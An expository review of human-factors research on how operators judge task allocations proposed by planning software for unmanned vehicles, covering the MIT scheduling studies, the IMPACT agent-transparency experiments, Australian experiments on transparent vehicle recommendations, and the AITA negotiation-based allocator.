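The experiments with the dial and the goals didn't test how many people would reject deliberately bad schedules. They also don't report how often people accepted a proposal or dragged in a task. The counts of goal changes come closest to a record of what-if requests, since operators changed the goals to see what schedule would result. The main findings of the consensus study concern performance, workload and attitudes, and the link it found between consensus and performance doesn't measure how often people correctly rejected a schedule.

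Some of the proposed schedules were probably bad, because the vehicles planned their searches only four waypoints ahead and could overlook unsearched areas further away. According to Cummings and colleagues, human guidance improved the system's performance by up to 50%, though not on tasks that needed fast, precise calculation. Operators evidently had knowledge the planner lacked, but they could supply it by creating search tasks on the map. A better mission score therefore doesn't show whether they had recognized a bad schedule on the comparison screen.

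The closest test of whether operators catch errors also came from the map. In the experiment on goals, four of the ten targets were initially labeled "unknown", and messages during the mission revealed whether they were hostile or friendly. The operator then had to correct the label, and until she did, the planner used outdated information, like the allocator with the old no-fly zone in the two-drone example. Both groups that could change the goals corrected these labels more accurately than people with fixed goals. However, participants learned what was wrong from the messages and didn't have to work it out from a suspicious schedule.

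There is also some evidence that operators could go along with the planner too readily. Clare's (2013) doctoral thesis, *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, found that frequent gamers were more prone to trust the planner too much. Gamers primed to trust it less performed 10% better than gamers primed to trust it more. This seems to conflict with the consensus study, in which people with gaming experience did better because they collaborated more. Both could be true if operators do best when they look at the planner's proposals when prompted but don't accept them without thinking. Overall performance can't show whether this is the case, because it reflects the effects of both behaviors together.

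Clare describes an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues that shows how much a count of bad schedules would depend on the goal used to judge them. Six people planned drone missions under instructions that stressed target value and time. The best plans by those two measures came from an interface that didn't let people adjust the planner's goals, but participants said afterwards that they had also considered risk. An experimenter who looked only at value and time would count someone as mistaken for rejecting the highest-scoring plan because it was dangerous.

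### One planner, one set of inputs

The case for the MIT display is that it presents the choice in terms an operator can use. Clare cites Hanson and colleagues, who found that people planning drone routes think more about overall goals than about optimizing numbers. An operator can judge whether losing a high-priority task is acceptable, even though she may have no opinion on whether a schedule's score should be 5% higher. She can also test a suspicion by dragging in a task, which she can't do with a table of bids for a single award.

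As in the two-drone example, solving again can expose a solver failure. Here, it would be a sign of failure if the planner fits in a missing task without dropping anything or reducing the area searched.

A specification error, by contrast, distorts all three shapes alike. If somebody gave a task the wrong priority, the ladder counts it at that priority in every schedule, and the green button flashes for a schedule that is better only by the mistaken score. The adjustable goals help with one kind of specification error, since an operator who has received new orders can tell the planner what now matters. They don't help with errors about the world, such as a wrong estimate of how fast the targets move. Somebody makes this estimate before each mission, and the vehicles use it to decide where undiscovered targets are likely to be. If it is too low, the vehicles may search the wrong places whichever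 schedule the operator picks.

The planner also cannot represent uncertainty about a vehicle's health or capabilities. An operator who hears that the boat's engine is failing might sensibly distrust a proposal that relies on the boat. But the screen doesn't show which tasks are assigned to the boat, and if she cancels the proposal, she keeps a schedule that the planner built assuming the engine works.

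## Plan charts and agent transparency in the IMPACT project

The MIT screen let an operator compare two schedules, but it didn't show which vehicle would do which task or why the planner had made its choices. A later US military project, IMPACT, showed both. The name stands for "Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies", where a UxV is any unmanned vehicle that flies, drives or sails. One operator directs a mixed team of these vehicles, and planning software proposes which ones to send. The researchers call this software an intelligent agent.

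Air Force researchers designed charts for comparing plans and tested mainly how quickly and how well people could use them. Army researchers tested how much of the agent's reasoning to show. Unlike the MIT experiments and Data61's field trials, the Army experiments deliberately included bad recommendations and counted how often people rejected them.

### Calling a play

An IMPACT operator gives orders by calling a play from a playbook, much as an American football coach does. For example, if an unknown boat approaches a naval base, the operator can call for an inspection without naming a vehicle. One program picks the vehicles and sensors, another plans the routes, and a third monitors the vehicles for departures from the plan. The vehicles set off only after the operator approves.

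*Visualization Methods for Communicating Unmanned Vehicle Plan Status* (Behymer, Ruff and colleagues, 2015) lists what the agent considers when it recommends a vehicle: the chance of success, the travel time, how long the vehicle can stay at the site, the fuel it needs and the effect on other tasks. A simple bid table leaves out the effect on other tasks, which is what explains the choice of B over A in the original two-drone example.

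| Candidate for task 1 | Time for task 1 | Time for task 2, done by the other drone |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 4 min | 12 min |
| Drone B | 6 min | 5 min |

A bid table for task 1 contains only the first column of times, in which A looks better. The second column shows that sending A adds 7 minutes to task 2. It also shows the operator, while she is thinking about task 1, the doubtful figure of 12 minutes, which may include a detour around a no-fly zone that no longer exists.

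### Bars, pies and parallel columns

Five measures in different units are hard to take in at a glance. Behymer and colleagues began with a chart for monitoring a plan already under way, and made a pie version and a bar version. Higher-priority measures had bigger slices in the pie chart and wider bars in the bar chart. Both charts used green for a measure that was on track, yellow for a slight deviation and red for a severe one.

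Twelve employees of Wright-Patterson Air Force Base each answered 192 questions about these charts, such as which measure was in a warning state. The chart disappeared before the possible answers came up, so people couldn't work backwards from them. They got 97% of the answers right overall and were significantly faster with the bars. They also slightly preferred the bars when the chart had five or seven measures, though some found the pies better looking.

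This experiment tested whether participants could read the charts. They did not have to choose a plan or judge whether one was good. A plan that sends the wrong drone stays green as long as the drone follows it. Participants took longest to answer questions about which of two measures had the higher priority. This matters for catching errors because an operator with new orders needs to make that comparison to see that the planner is still following the old ones.

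Giving every candidate plan its own bar chart would take up too much of the screen, so the Air Force Research Laboratory designed a Plan Comparison Chart, which resembles a parallel-coordinates plot. Each measure has a vertical column, and each plan has a colour and a letter. A plan's position in a column shows how well it does on that measure. The most important measure is on the left, and wider columns again mean higher priority. An operator who asks why the agent prefers plan B to plan C can see, for instance, that B arrives sooner while C can stay longer.

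The columns share one scale, which makes the chart compact but can mislead. Suppose three plans take 15, 16 and 17 minutes to arrive and use 5, 13 and 21 units of fuel. If the software stretches each column so that the best plan is at the top and the worst at the bottom, the plans are spaced identically in both columns, even though the arrival times differ by 2 minutes and the worst plan uses more than four times as much fuel as the best. The laboratory's chart partly addresses this with dashed yellow and red lines at threshold values, so an operator can see whether the worst plan on a measure is still good enough.

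### One plan, four or eight

Behymer, Ruff and colleagues (2019) tested how many plans to display. Each task had eight possible plans, which differed in points earned, time taken, fuel used and the chance that an enemy would detect the vehicle. The display showed the single plan with the most points, the four plans with the most points, the four that were each best on one measure, or all eight. The single-plan display was significantly less effective than the others, none of which was clearly best.

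The researchers in this experiment balanced the eight plans so that none was clearly best, which made it difficult to say who had chosen well. For example, one plan might earn 25 points in 16 minutes with a 50% chance of detection, and another 10 points in 5 minutes with a 17% chance. If detection forfeits the points, the first plan earns 12.5 points on average and the second 8.3. But the second earns about twice as much per minute, so someone with many tasks could reasonably prefer it.

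In a follow-up, twelve people at a US Air Force base had 30 seconds to choose each plan, with one, four or eight plans on display. They worked with two versions of the agent. Agent A ranked the plans on all four measures, while agent B left out the chance of detection. The participants knew this from their training.

With agent B, people scored lower when they saw one plan than when they saw four. They chose fastest with four plans, about 3 seconds faster than with eight, and slowest with one, probably because they kept calling up details of the plans that the display left out. With agent A, there were more detections when people saw eight plans than when they saw one or four. The researchers had expected more detections with agent B, and they suggest that knowing about its blind spot may have made people watch for detection themselves.

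Ignoring detection is a specification error in the agent's goals, so this result is mildly encouraging. People can make up for a flaw in an allocator if they know what it is. But the experiment didn't test whether they could discover the flaw, since they learned about it before they began.

Participants' choices matched the agent's recommendation only 35% of the time. Many said they didn't rely on either agent, and several wanted to know how much weight the agent gave each measure. The follow-up partly measured the quality of people's choices, through their scores and detections. But it didn't separate good recommendations from bad ones, so the 35% could reflect careful checking or a habit of ignoring the agent.

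Ratings alone are even weaker evidence. Outside IMPACT, Fouse, Marshall and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of a Human-Machine Teaming Approach for Probabilistic Maritime Mission Planning*, asked 22 people to try two layouts for choosing among plans to launch drones from commercial ships. On a scale from 1 to 10, people rated their confidence that they had assessed the plans accurately at 8.09 with a layout that lined up the measures across plans, and at 6.82 with a list. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .076), and people generally preferred whichever layout they had used second. The study did not check whether the people who felt more confident had assessed the plans better.

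### Three levels of transparency

The charts show how the plans compare, but not necessarily how the agent arrived at its recommendation. The participants who wanted to know the agent's weights were asking for what the Army researchers call transparency. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) divides transparency into three levels. The levels are based on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and projects what will happen next.

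Applied to the two drones, the levels might look like this.

| Level | What the screen shows | Two-drone example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's goals and proposed actions | B does task 1 and A does task 2, to minimise total flying time |
| 2 | The agent's reasoning and the constraints it considered | B would need 12 minutes for task 2 because of a no-fly zone |
| 3 | Predicted outcomes and their uncertainty | Total flying time will be 11 minutes, if the travel times are right |

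An operator who knows that the zone no longer exists could catch the error at level 2. At level 1 she would see only an odd choice of drone, and the level 3 prediction would not help her much by itself. But the levels don't have to build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome.

Uncertainty is especially important in the model because an agent often has to fill gaps in its information with assumptions. The first Army experiment displayed uncertainty as part of level 3. The researchers later added it separately to test its effect.

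Chen and colleagues say they don't expect trust to rise with transparency. If a screen shows that the agent is unreliable, people should trust it less. The aim is for people to accept the agent's correct recommendations more often and its wrong ones less often. By this standard, a display that raised trust in every plan would have failed, even if people liked it.

### Right five times in eight

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed two drones, two ground vehicles and two boats on missions from a simulated commander. For each mission, the agent recommended a plan (plan A) and offered a back-up (plan B). Each person carried out eight missions with level 1 alone, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels.

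In three of every eight missions, plan A was wrong because the agent lacked some information, such as a change in the commander's intent or a new intelligence report. The participant had to notice that this information undermined the agent's recommendation. These mistakes were specification errors, much like the outdated no-fly zone.

Suppose the agent recommends a boat because it will arrive first, and the commander then says that staying hidden matters more than speed. At level 1, the operator sees the boat and its route and must work out for herself whether the new order affects the recommendation. At level 2, she also sees that the agent chose the boat for its speed, so she can spot the conflict with the new order much more easily.

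The results fit this account. Proper use and correct rejection were both significantly higher when participants saw the agent's reasoning than when they saw only the plans, and both were highest with all three levels. Accepting more recommendations overall could not have raised both, so the participants as a group were better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Neither their workload nor their response time increased significantly.

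People also had more trust in the agent's ability to suggest and make decisions when they saw more levels, although their trust in its ability to analyse information didn't change significantly. With all three levels, they thought its decisions were more accurate, even though they caught more of its errors and it was right in five missions out of eight at every level.

The extra trust did not stop people from rejecting bad plans, which makes that combination less worrying. The measurements are fairly coarse, though. The researchers analysed trust only after the first block of missions, when each person had seen just one of the three settings. Each person met only three wrong recommendations per setting, so an individual's rate of correct rejection could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. The improvement is therefore evidence about the group, and can't be used to identify which operators would be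 reliable.

### Adding uncertainty

*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) describes a second experiment, with 53 people, that separated uncertainty from the other predictions. The agent helped people defend a base with a mixed team of vehicles, and its first choice was again right in five missions out of eight. This time the plainest screen showed the agent's reasoning, a second added predicted outcomes, and a third added uncertainty. The predictions appeared on a line graph that the Air Force had developed, with measures such as time to target, fuel use and sensor coverage side by side.

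| | Mercado and colleagues | 53-person experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Total correct responses | Rose with transparency | Significantly higher on both richer screens than on the plainest |
| Proper use | Higher with reasoning, highest with all three levels | Highest with uncertainty |
| Correct rejections | Higher with reasoning, highest with all three levels | Highest with uncertainty |
| Trust in the agent's analysis | No significant difference | Highest with uncertainty |
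| Trust in the agent's suggestions | Highest with all three levels | Highest with predictions but no uncertainty |
| Workload | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Response time | No significant difference | Longest with uncertainty |
| Rated usability | Highest with all three levels | Highest with predictions, lowest with uncertainty |

The screen with uncertainty produced the best decisions but the lowest usability ratings, and people trusted the agent's suggestions less than when the screen omitted uncertainty. A designer who relied on ratings would have dropped the uncertainty, even though people made somewhat worse decisions without it. But the significant differences in proper use and correct rejection were between the screen with uncertainty and the plainest screen, which also lacked predictions, so uncertainty alone may have contributed little.

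Other results from the same research programme show a similar split. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2016), usability appeared to fall when the interface showed uncertainty, while performance and reliance on key parts of the interface rose. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, reporting on two experiments based on the model, found that transparency increased trust only to a degree and that adding uncertainty information did not increase it further.

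*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed these and related experiments for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. People generally performed better when they could see the agent's reasoning, but in some experiments further information made them perform worse. The findings on trust conflicted. Mercado and colleagues found that trust rose when the screen included uncertainty, but in another experiment it rose with the agent's reasoning and not with uncertainty. Bhaskara concluded that it was unclear how much information to show, or what type, and called for research into why transparency has these effects.

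### Rerouting a convoy

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) provides the clearest example of extra information doing harm. It reports two experiments, run outside IMPACT, in which people supervised a convoy of a manned ground vehicle, an unmanned ground vehicle and a drone. An agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes as events came up, and people had to accept or reject each one while watching camera views for threats. They were choosing routes rather than assigning tasks to vehicles, but they faced the same problem of when to overrule a planner.

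RoboLeader made six suggestions in each scenario, and two of them were wrong. Wright and colleagues studied complacency, which here meant accepting a suggestion that participants should have rejected. One group saw only the suggestion. A second group also saw a reason, such as dense fog in the area, and a third saw the suggestion, the reason and the time of the report.

In the first experiment, people had information about events on their current route but not on the suggested alternative. Those who saw a reason for the suggestion rejected wrong suggestions significantly more often. Adding the time of the report undid some of this benefit. People became more complacent and performed worse, and their trust matched the agent's reliability less well.

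The harm from a time stamp fits poorly with the no-fly example, where the operator needs to question the age of the data. The difference may be that she knows from another source that the zone no longer exists. An operator who learns only that a report of fog is an hour old has a new doubt and no obvious way to settle it. Wright and colleagues attribute the result to ambiguity, and an operator watching several screens may well respond to ambiguity by letting the agent decide.

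In the second experiment, participants also had information about the suggested route. This time, access to the agent's reasoning had little effect on complacency, and individual differences seemed to matter more. Wright and colleagues concluded that giving operators more information about their surroundings may offset some of the harm done by confusing explanations. The experiment also suggests that explanations help most when they provide information the operator can't already see.

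### Why these errors were easier to catch

The richer screens in IMPACT may therefore have helped because they contained the facts needed for the decision, rather than because they explained the agent's reasoning. If the commander wants a vehicle that can stay on site for an hour, and the screen shows a prediction that plan A's vehicle can stay for 20 minutes, the operator can reject plan A without knowing why the agent recommended it. An ordinary table of the two plans might have helped just as much.

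The objection is strongest for level 3, which consists largely of such predictions. It is weaker for the step from level 1 to level 2 in Mercado and colleagues' experiment, where detection still improved when the agent's rationale was added. But a rationale usually contains facts too. From "Chosen because it is fastest", the operator learns about the vehicle's speed as well as the agent's reason for choosing it. To separate the effect of the facts from that of the reasoning, an experiment would have to give all participants the same facts about both plans and vary only whether the screen showed how the agent had used them. Wright and colleagues' second experiment comes closest to this, and there the reasoning made little difference.

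The distinction may matter little to an operator, as long as she catches the error. It matters more to designers, because facts about the plans can help against a specification error only if those facts are correct. In the IMPACT missions, the agent's errors came from missing outside information, not from its figures for the vehicles. Participants received that information through alerts on the same screen, so the experiments tested whether they could combine two pieces of available information. If a vehicle's speed is mistyped, the operator gets no alert, and every prediction on the screen repeats the mistake.

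The agent's high error rate probably also helped participants reject bad plans. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been wrong in three missions out of eight, and anyone paying attention would soon have learned to check. Few organisations would keep using an allocator with that error rate. With a system that is wrong once in a hundred missions, an operator might approve dozens of good plans in a row and could easily stop reading the reasons. Experimenters have a practical reason to use a high error rate, since at one error in a hundred a participant would need about 300 missions to see three bad plans. But the measured rates of correct rejection can't simply be applied to a reliable system.

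Finally, the better plan was always one of the two the agent offered, so a participant who rejected plan A had only to choose plan B. Someone guessing at random would have caught half of the bad recommendations. Because the agent also supplied the alternative, or foil, participants did not have to think of one, specify it or find out how it would affect the rest of the team.

Chen and colleagues' table of outcomes includes a case in which the operator rightly rejects a bad recommendation but replaces it with something else that is wrong. This can't happen in their design because the operator has only two plans to choose from, and one of them is right. It could happen often with four drones and seven tasks, since an operator who correctly rejects one plan still has thousands of others to choose from.

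## Australian experiments on advice about which vehicle to send

In the first US Army experiment on IMPACT, each person saw only three wrong recommendations at each transparency setting. Shayne Loft, Monica Tatasciore and colleagues at the University of Western Australia have since run similar experiments with many more missions, up to 200 per person, 50 of them with wrong advice. They designed the screens with advice from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, for which Bhaskara had reviewed the earlier research. In most of these experiments, more transparency made people better at accepting correct advice but no better at rejecting wrong advice.

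### One mission

The participant has to choose which of two unmanned air, ground or sea vehicles to send to a search area. A map shows their routes and three numbers for each vehicle: the time it needs, how easily others could detect it and how much fuel it uses. Lower is better for all three. Another window shows the weight of each number. If the weights are 80%, 10% and 10%, only the first number matters, but if they are 45%, 45% and 10%, the participant has to work out which vehicle is better on two of the three.

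The map also has four yellow symbols for conditions such as rain or traffic, each with an amount to add to or subtract from one of the numbers. A symbol counts only if it lies on a vehicle's route. Software called the Recommender does these sums, recommends one vehicle as plan A and lists the other as plan B. The participant chooses one, usually within 25 to 60 seconds, and then finds out whether the choice was right.

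When the Recommender is wrong, it has left out a relevant symbol, added the wrong amount, or both. In an invented example, time has 80% of the weight, and a drone needs 20 minutes while a ground vehicle needs 30. Rain on the drone's route adds 14 minutes, so the ground vehicle is the right choice. If the Recommender leaves out the rain, it recommends the drone.

| Transparency | What the screen adds | What it would show in this mission |
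|---|---|---|
| Low | Bigger table rows for numbers with more weight | Time has the biggest row |
| Medium | The Recommender's final scores, and which vehicle it rates better on each | Drone 20, ground vehicle 30, drone "better" |
| High | The conditions it counted and the amounts it added or subtracted | No rain symbol above the drone's bar |

The map shows the rain at every transparency level, so the participant can always catch the error by doing the sum. With high transparency, she can also notice that the rain symbol is missing from the graph. But she can't simply reject every plan whose graph contains a mistake, because the researchers included some mistakes that didn't change which vehicle was best.

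The IMPACT experiments could not separate the effect of showing the agent's reasoning from the effect of giving participants new facts about the plans. In the Australian task, participants have all the necessary facts from the start, and high transparency adds only the software's reasoning.

### Where the extra accuracy comes from

The most detailed figures come from *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024). In this study, 131 students each did 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high, and the advice was wrong in a quarter of the missions. Students accepted correct advice 91% of the time with high transparency and 86% with low. They rejected wrong advice 73% of the time with high transparency and 72% with low, which was not a significant difference.

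Sensitivity (d′) nevertheless rose significantly, from 1.81 to 2.15. Based on the average rates, about nine-tenths of the gain came from participants accepting correct advice more often. Bias (c) shifted further towards agreeing with the advice, from −0.25 to −0.39.

The average rates allow a rough calculation of what each change would have done on its own.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
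|---|---|---|
| Low transparency, measured | 86% | 72% |
| High transparency, measured | 91% | 73% |
| Better sensitivity only, calculated | 89% | 77% |
| More inclination to agree only, calculated | 88% | 68% |

People became better at telling right advice from wrong, unlike in Benk and Miller's word puzzles, but they also became more inclined to agree with the advice. Without the greater inclination to agree, they would have caught about 77% of the wrong advice. Instead, it cancelled most of the gain in catching wrong advice.

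At these rates, people would make about four more correct decisions per 100 missions with high transparency than with low, a fairly modest benefit. Almost all of these would be decisions to accept good plans they would otherwise have rejected. They would accept about seven of the 25 bad plans at either level. Students chose correctly in about 83% of their practice missions without advice, about the same as with advice and low transparency. They had little experience at that stage, so this figure may understate how well they could do alone.

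High transparency may help people drop objections based on their own arithmetic mistakes, because they can compare their sums with the Recommender's. But it also lets them skip the sums and rely on the labels "better" and "poorer". Together, these two effects would produce roughly this pattern, though the experiment can't confirm them because it did not track where people looked.

### The same pattern in other experiments

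*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) compared medium and high transparency, with an adviser that was either fairly or highly reliable. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments that compared low and high transparency and also let people choose between them. From the fourth row on, the table shows how results changed with more transparency.

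| | Gegoff and colleagues (2023) | *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | Tatasciore and colleagues, first experiment | Tatasciore and colleagues, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 193 | 131 | 73 | 88 |
| Share of wrong advice | At most 35% or 10% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Levels compared | Medium and high | Low and high | Low and high | Low and high |
| Right advice accepted | 88% to 94% | 86% to 91% | 88% to 92% | Rose |
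| Wrong advice rejected | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Sensitivity | Not calculated | Rose | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Inclination to agree | Not calculated | Rose | Rose | No significant difference |
| Time for a correct decision | 18.0 to 13.5 s | 11.7 to 10.7 s | No significant difference | Fell |
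| Workload | 57.6 to 53.0 out of 100 | 4.5 to 4.2 out of 10 | Not compared | No significant difference |
| Trust | No significant difference | 2.4 to 2.6 out of 5 | Not compared | No significant difference |
| People's own confidence | No significant difference | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

The 88% and 94% for Gegoff and colleagues are based on a stricter measure than the other figures. Their participants also had to say whether the Recommender's information was accurate, and accepting correct advice counted only if that answer was also correct.

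Tatasciore and colleagues suspected that their first experiment had weakened the usual benefit by mixing low- and high-transparency missions and by giving people six seconds to study each mission before the advice appeared. In the second experiment, they removed the preview and put low- and high-transparency missions in separate blocks. Sensitivity still did not differ significantly overall (p = .07), but in participants' last block it was higher with high transparency than with low. Participants may need practice before the extra information helps them.

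The researchers then pooled these two experiments with four of their earlier ones. On average, high transparency led people to accept right advice more often and increased their sensitivity, trust and inclination to agree. It also reduced decision time and workload, but people did not reject significantly more wrong advice.

In an experiment that Bhaskara and colleagues published in 2021, more transparency made participants more inclined to agree with advice, less likely to reject wrong advice and less able to tell right advice from wrong, according to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. This experiment can't be one of the four earlier ones in the pooled analysis, because sensitivity rose in all four. The pooled gain in sensitivity may therefore be slightly overstated, and including Bhaskara's experiment would also have made the result for wrong advice look worse.

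### When the adviser is usually right

Gegoff and colleagues tested the effects of changing the software's reliability. The Recommender gave fully accurate information in either 65% or 90% of the 120 missions. In some of the remaining missions, it made a mistake but still recommended the right vehicle, so it recommended the wrong one in fewer than 35% or 10% of missions, respectively.

With medium transparency, people working with the less reliable Recommender accepted its correct advice less often. With high transparency, reliability made no significant difference, probably because people could check each calculation instead of relying on the software's reputation. This result is useful to an organisation whose operators keep overruling a mediocre allocator when it is right.

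The results for wrong advice were less encouraging. With high transparency, people rejected 76% of wrong advice from the less reliable Recommender but only 65% from the more reliable one. With medium transparency, they rejected 67% of the more reliable Recommender's wrong advice, so the extra information at high transparency did not help. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people examined the display less closely when they expected the software to be right.

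The drop from 76% to 65% is only tentative evidence. It was significant in a planned comparison, but the overall test for an interaction between transparency and reliability was not (p = .12). Each person with the more reliable Recommender also received at most 12 pieces of wrong advice. Still, the drop fits the concern that the IMPACT results would not apply to a more reliable system.

This is also the only experiment in the table in which people rated their confidence in their own choices, from 1 to 10 after every mission. Neither transparency nor reliability significantly changed people's average confidence in their correct decisions. People who were more confident in those decisions also tended to reject more wrong advice, which suggests that their confidence was partly justified. Gegoff and colleagues analysed confidence only for correct decisions, so their results don't show whether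 high transparency made people more confident when they accepted a bad plan.

### Time pressure and stakes

Operators often have to decide quickly. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds per mission. With less time, participants used the advice less accurately and reported more workload. High transparency improved accuracy and raised trust, but it didn't reduce the harm from time pressure. The same group found in other work that high transparency didn't make up for the harm from a second task either.

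Higher stakes seem to help people catch errors, though the evidence conflicts. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) used financial incentives to make some decisions riskier than others. Participants could pay to check the advice with a calculator. When the stakes were high, they used the calculator more, rejected wrong advice more often and reported a higher workload.

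In that experiment, increased transparency instead led people to use the calculator less, and their decisions were no more accurate. Loft and colleagues count this as a benefit, because people avoided paying for checks and took no longer over high-risk decisions than low-risk ones. But an explanation that replaces the calculator could be a problem for an organisation that wants operators to verify plans independently, because the explanation may repeat the software's errors.

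In their first experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues also cut people's bonus more for mistakes on high-risk missions, but risk had no significant effect on accuracy and didn't make people ask for more transparency. The researchers doubt that participants failed to take the risk seriously, because Loft and colleagues had used the same kind of incentive successfully. The calculator might explain part of the difference, because it gave worried participants a separate way to check, but neither experiment tested this.

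### Advice with a stated confidence

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also tested a much simpler cue. About half the participants were shown whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. The researchers had explained that these meant 90% and 60% confident, and the advice was right at those rates.

| Stated confidence | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
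|---|---|---|
| Somewhat confident | 87% | 74% |
| Highly confident | 91% | 64% |

People rejected more wrong advice when the Recommender was less confident, but they also rejected more right advice. Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the two labels, so people mainly changed their threshold for accepting advice. This was a sensible response to the label, but people who saw the labels did no better overall than people who didn't. The labels also didn't make high transparency more useful, although the researchers had hoped low confidence would prompt people to study the graph.

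In a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots who saw how confident a decision aid was did become less prone to over-rely on it. Its low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting it was usually correct. In the Australian experiment, "somewhat confident" advice was still more likely to be right than wrong, so always rejecting it would have made people less accurate. An allocator that can identify plans that are probably bad could usefully flag its uncertainty about them, but a label for mild doubt helps the operator much less.

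Higher stakes, a less reliable adviser and lower stated confidence each led people to reject wrong advice more often in at least one experiment. All three gave people a reason to check the advice. High transparency makes checking easier, but people may not use it if they see no reason to doubt the advice.

### Letting people choose

Tatasciore and colleagues thought people might study extra information more carefully if they had asked for it. In one block of each experiment, they let participants choose low or high transparency for each mission. High transparency cost participants no money and caused no delay, but they chose it for only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, where 21 of the 88 participants never chose it and 12 always did.

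Letting people choose the transparency level did not significantly improve sensitivity or the rejection of wrong advice compared with either fixed level. In the first experiment, it increased workload. In the second, people trusted the Recommender more when they could choose than when they had only low transparency.

People chose high transparency more often for missions they had rated as difficult. This is a reasonable strategy if the software makes more mistakes on hard problems. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an experiment about steering ships to avoid collisions, made the automation's error rate rise with difficulty because real systems plausibly behave that way. But difficulty is a poor guide to specification errors. A mistyped speed can lead to the wrong choice on an easy mission, and the operator may see no reason to look further.

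### Extra information without a recommendation

Another possibility is to remove the recommendation, so that people have to use the information themselves. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested this with 142 students. One group saw only the map and the weights, a second also saw the software's final scores, and a third saw how the software had calculated them. Everyone did 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. The recommendation was wrong in 17.5% of missions.

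People chose the right vehicle 89% of the time with a recommendation and 85% without. Accepting every recommendation would have been right 82.5% of the time, so people did a little better than the recommendations alone. When judging whether the software's information was accurate, they were right 93% of the time with a recommendation and 94% without. This fits the idea that a recommendation makes people check less, though the difference is only one percentage point.

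The extra information improved people's choices significantly only when they also had a recommendation. People with both were right 91% of the time, while those with the information but no recommendation were right 86% of the time, no better than people with only the map and weights. However, in the overall test, the effect of the information did not depend significantly on the recommendation (p = .28), so this difference may not be reliable. The main results combine missions with right and wrong recommendations, so the 91% doesn't show whether participants caught more of the wrong ones.

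### Do the reviews agree?

According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, reviews by Bhaskara and colleagues (2020), van de Merwe and colleagues (2022) and Sargent and colleagues (2023) indicate that more transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or increasing their workload. The results of the Australian experiments are mostly consistent with this, and their graphs and symbols sometimes made people faster. The reviews aren't entirely independent of these experiments, since Loft and Bhaskara wrote one of them.

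However, the summary of Tatasciore and colleagues' paper on the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's website begins by saying that greater transparency "improves human accuracy of automation use". This matches the pooled analysis, but a designer who read only the summary wouldn't learn that greater transparency didn't significantly increase the share of wrong advice people caught.

In the IMPACT experiments, by contrast, people rejected more wrong recommendations with the most detailed screens. The difference may come from the extra facts on those screens or from the IMPACT agent's higher error rate, but no experiment in either series tested which explanation is right.

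## AITA, which answers with a simulated negotiation

In the experiments on advice about vehicles, the people judging an allocation didn't have to carry it out. When the team consists of people, each member has a stake in the result and may well ask why a colleague didn't get the task instead. In *‘Why Didn’t You Allocate This Task to Them?’*, Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2024) describe AITA (Artificially Intelligent Task Allocator), which is built to answer this question. They posted the first version in 2020. Their examples include assigning teachers to classes and nurses to wards, but researchers who work on robot teams, including Schneider and colleagues, also cite AITA.

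A central allocator is efficient, but a team member who knows little about her colleagues' work may think her share is unfair. Members would be more likely to accept an allocation they negotiated themselves, but negotiating would take time and require them to keep telling each other their costs. AITA simulates the negotiation instead.

### Reasoning back from the last offer

Each member has a cost for each task, which can reflect skill, effort or preference. The cost is infinite if the member can't do the task. A member's cost for an allocation is the sum of her costs for the tasks it gives her. A separate cost measures how well the allocation serves the team. In an ordinary auction, each robot works out its own bids, whereas AITA has everyone's costs and simulates every member's side of the negotiation.

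In the simulation, AITA makes the first offer and the members then take turns. Each member offers the allocation with the lowest cost to them among those not yet offered, while AITA offers the one with the lowest team cost. If anyone rejects an offer, the next participant makes one. A factor applied to the costs at each step accounts for the time spent negotiating.

In an invented example with two tasks, Ann needs 2 hours for task 1 and 3 for task 2, while Bo needs 4 and 2. The team's cost is the total number of hours. If we ignore the cost of delay, the offers would come in this order.

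| Turn | Who offers | Task 1 | Task 2 | Ann's hours | Bo's hours | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AITA | Ann | Bo | 2 | 2 | Both accept |
| 2 | Ann | Bo | Bo | 0 | 6 | Bo rejects |
| 3 | Bo | Ann | Ann | 5 | 0 | Ann rejects |
| 4 | AITA | Bo | Ann | 3 | 4 | Stands, as the only one left |

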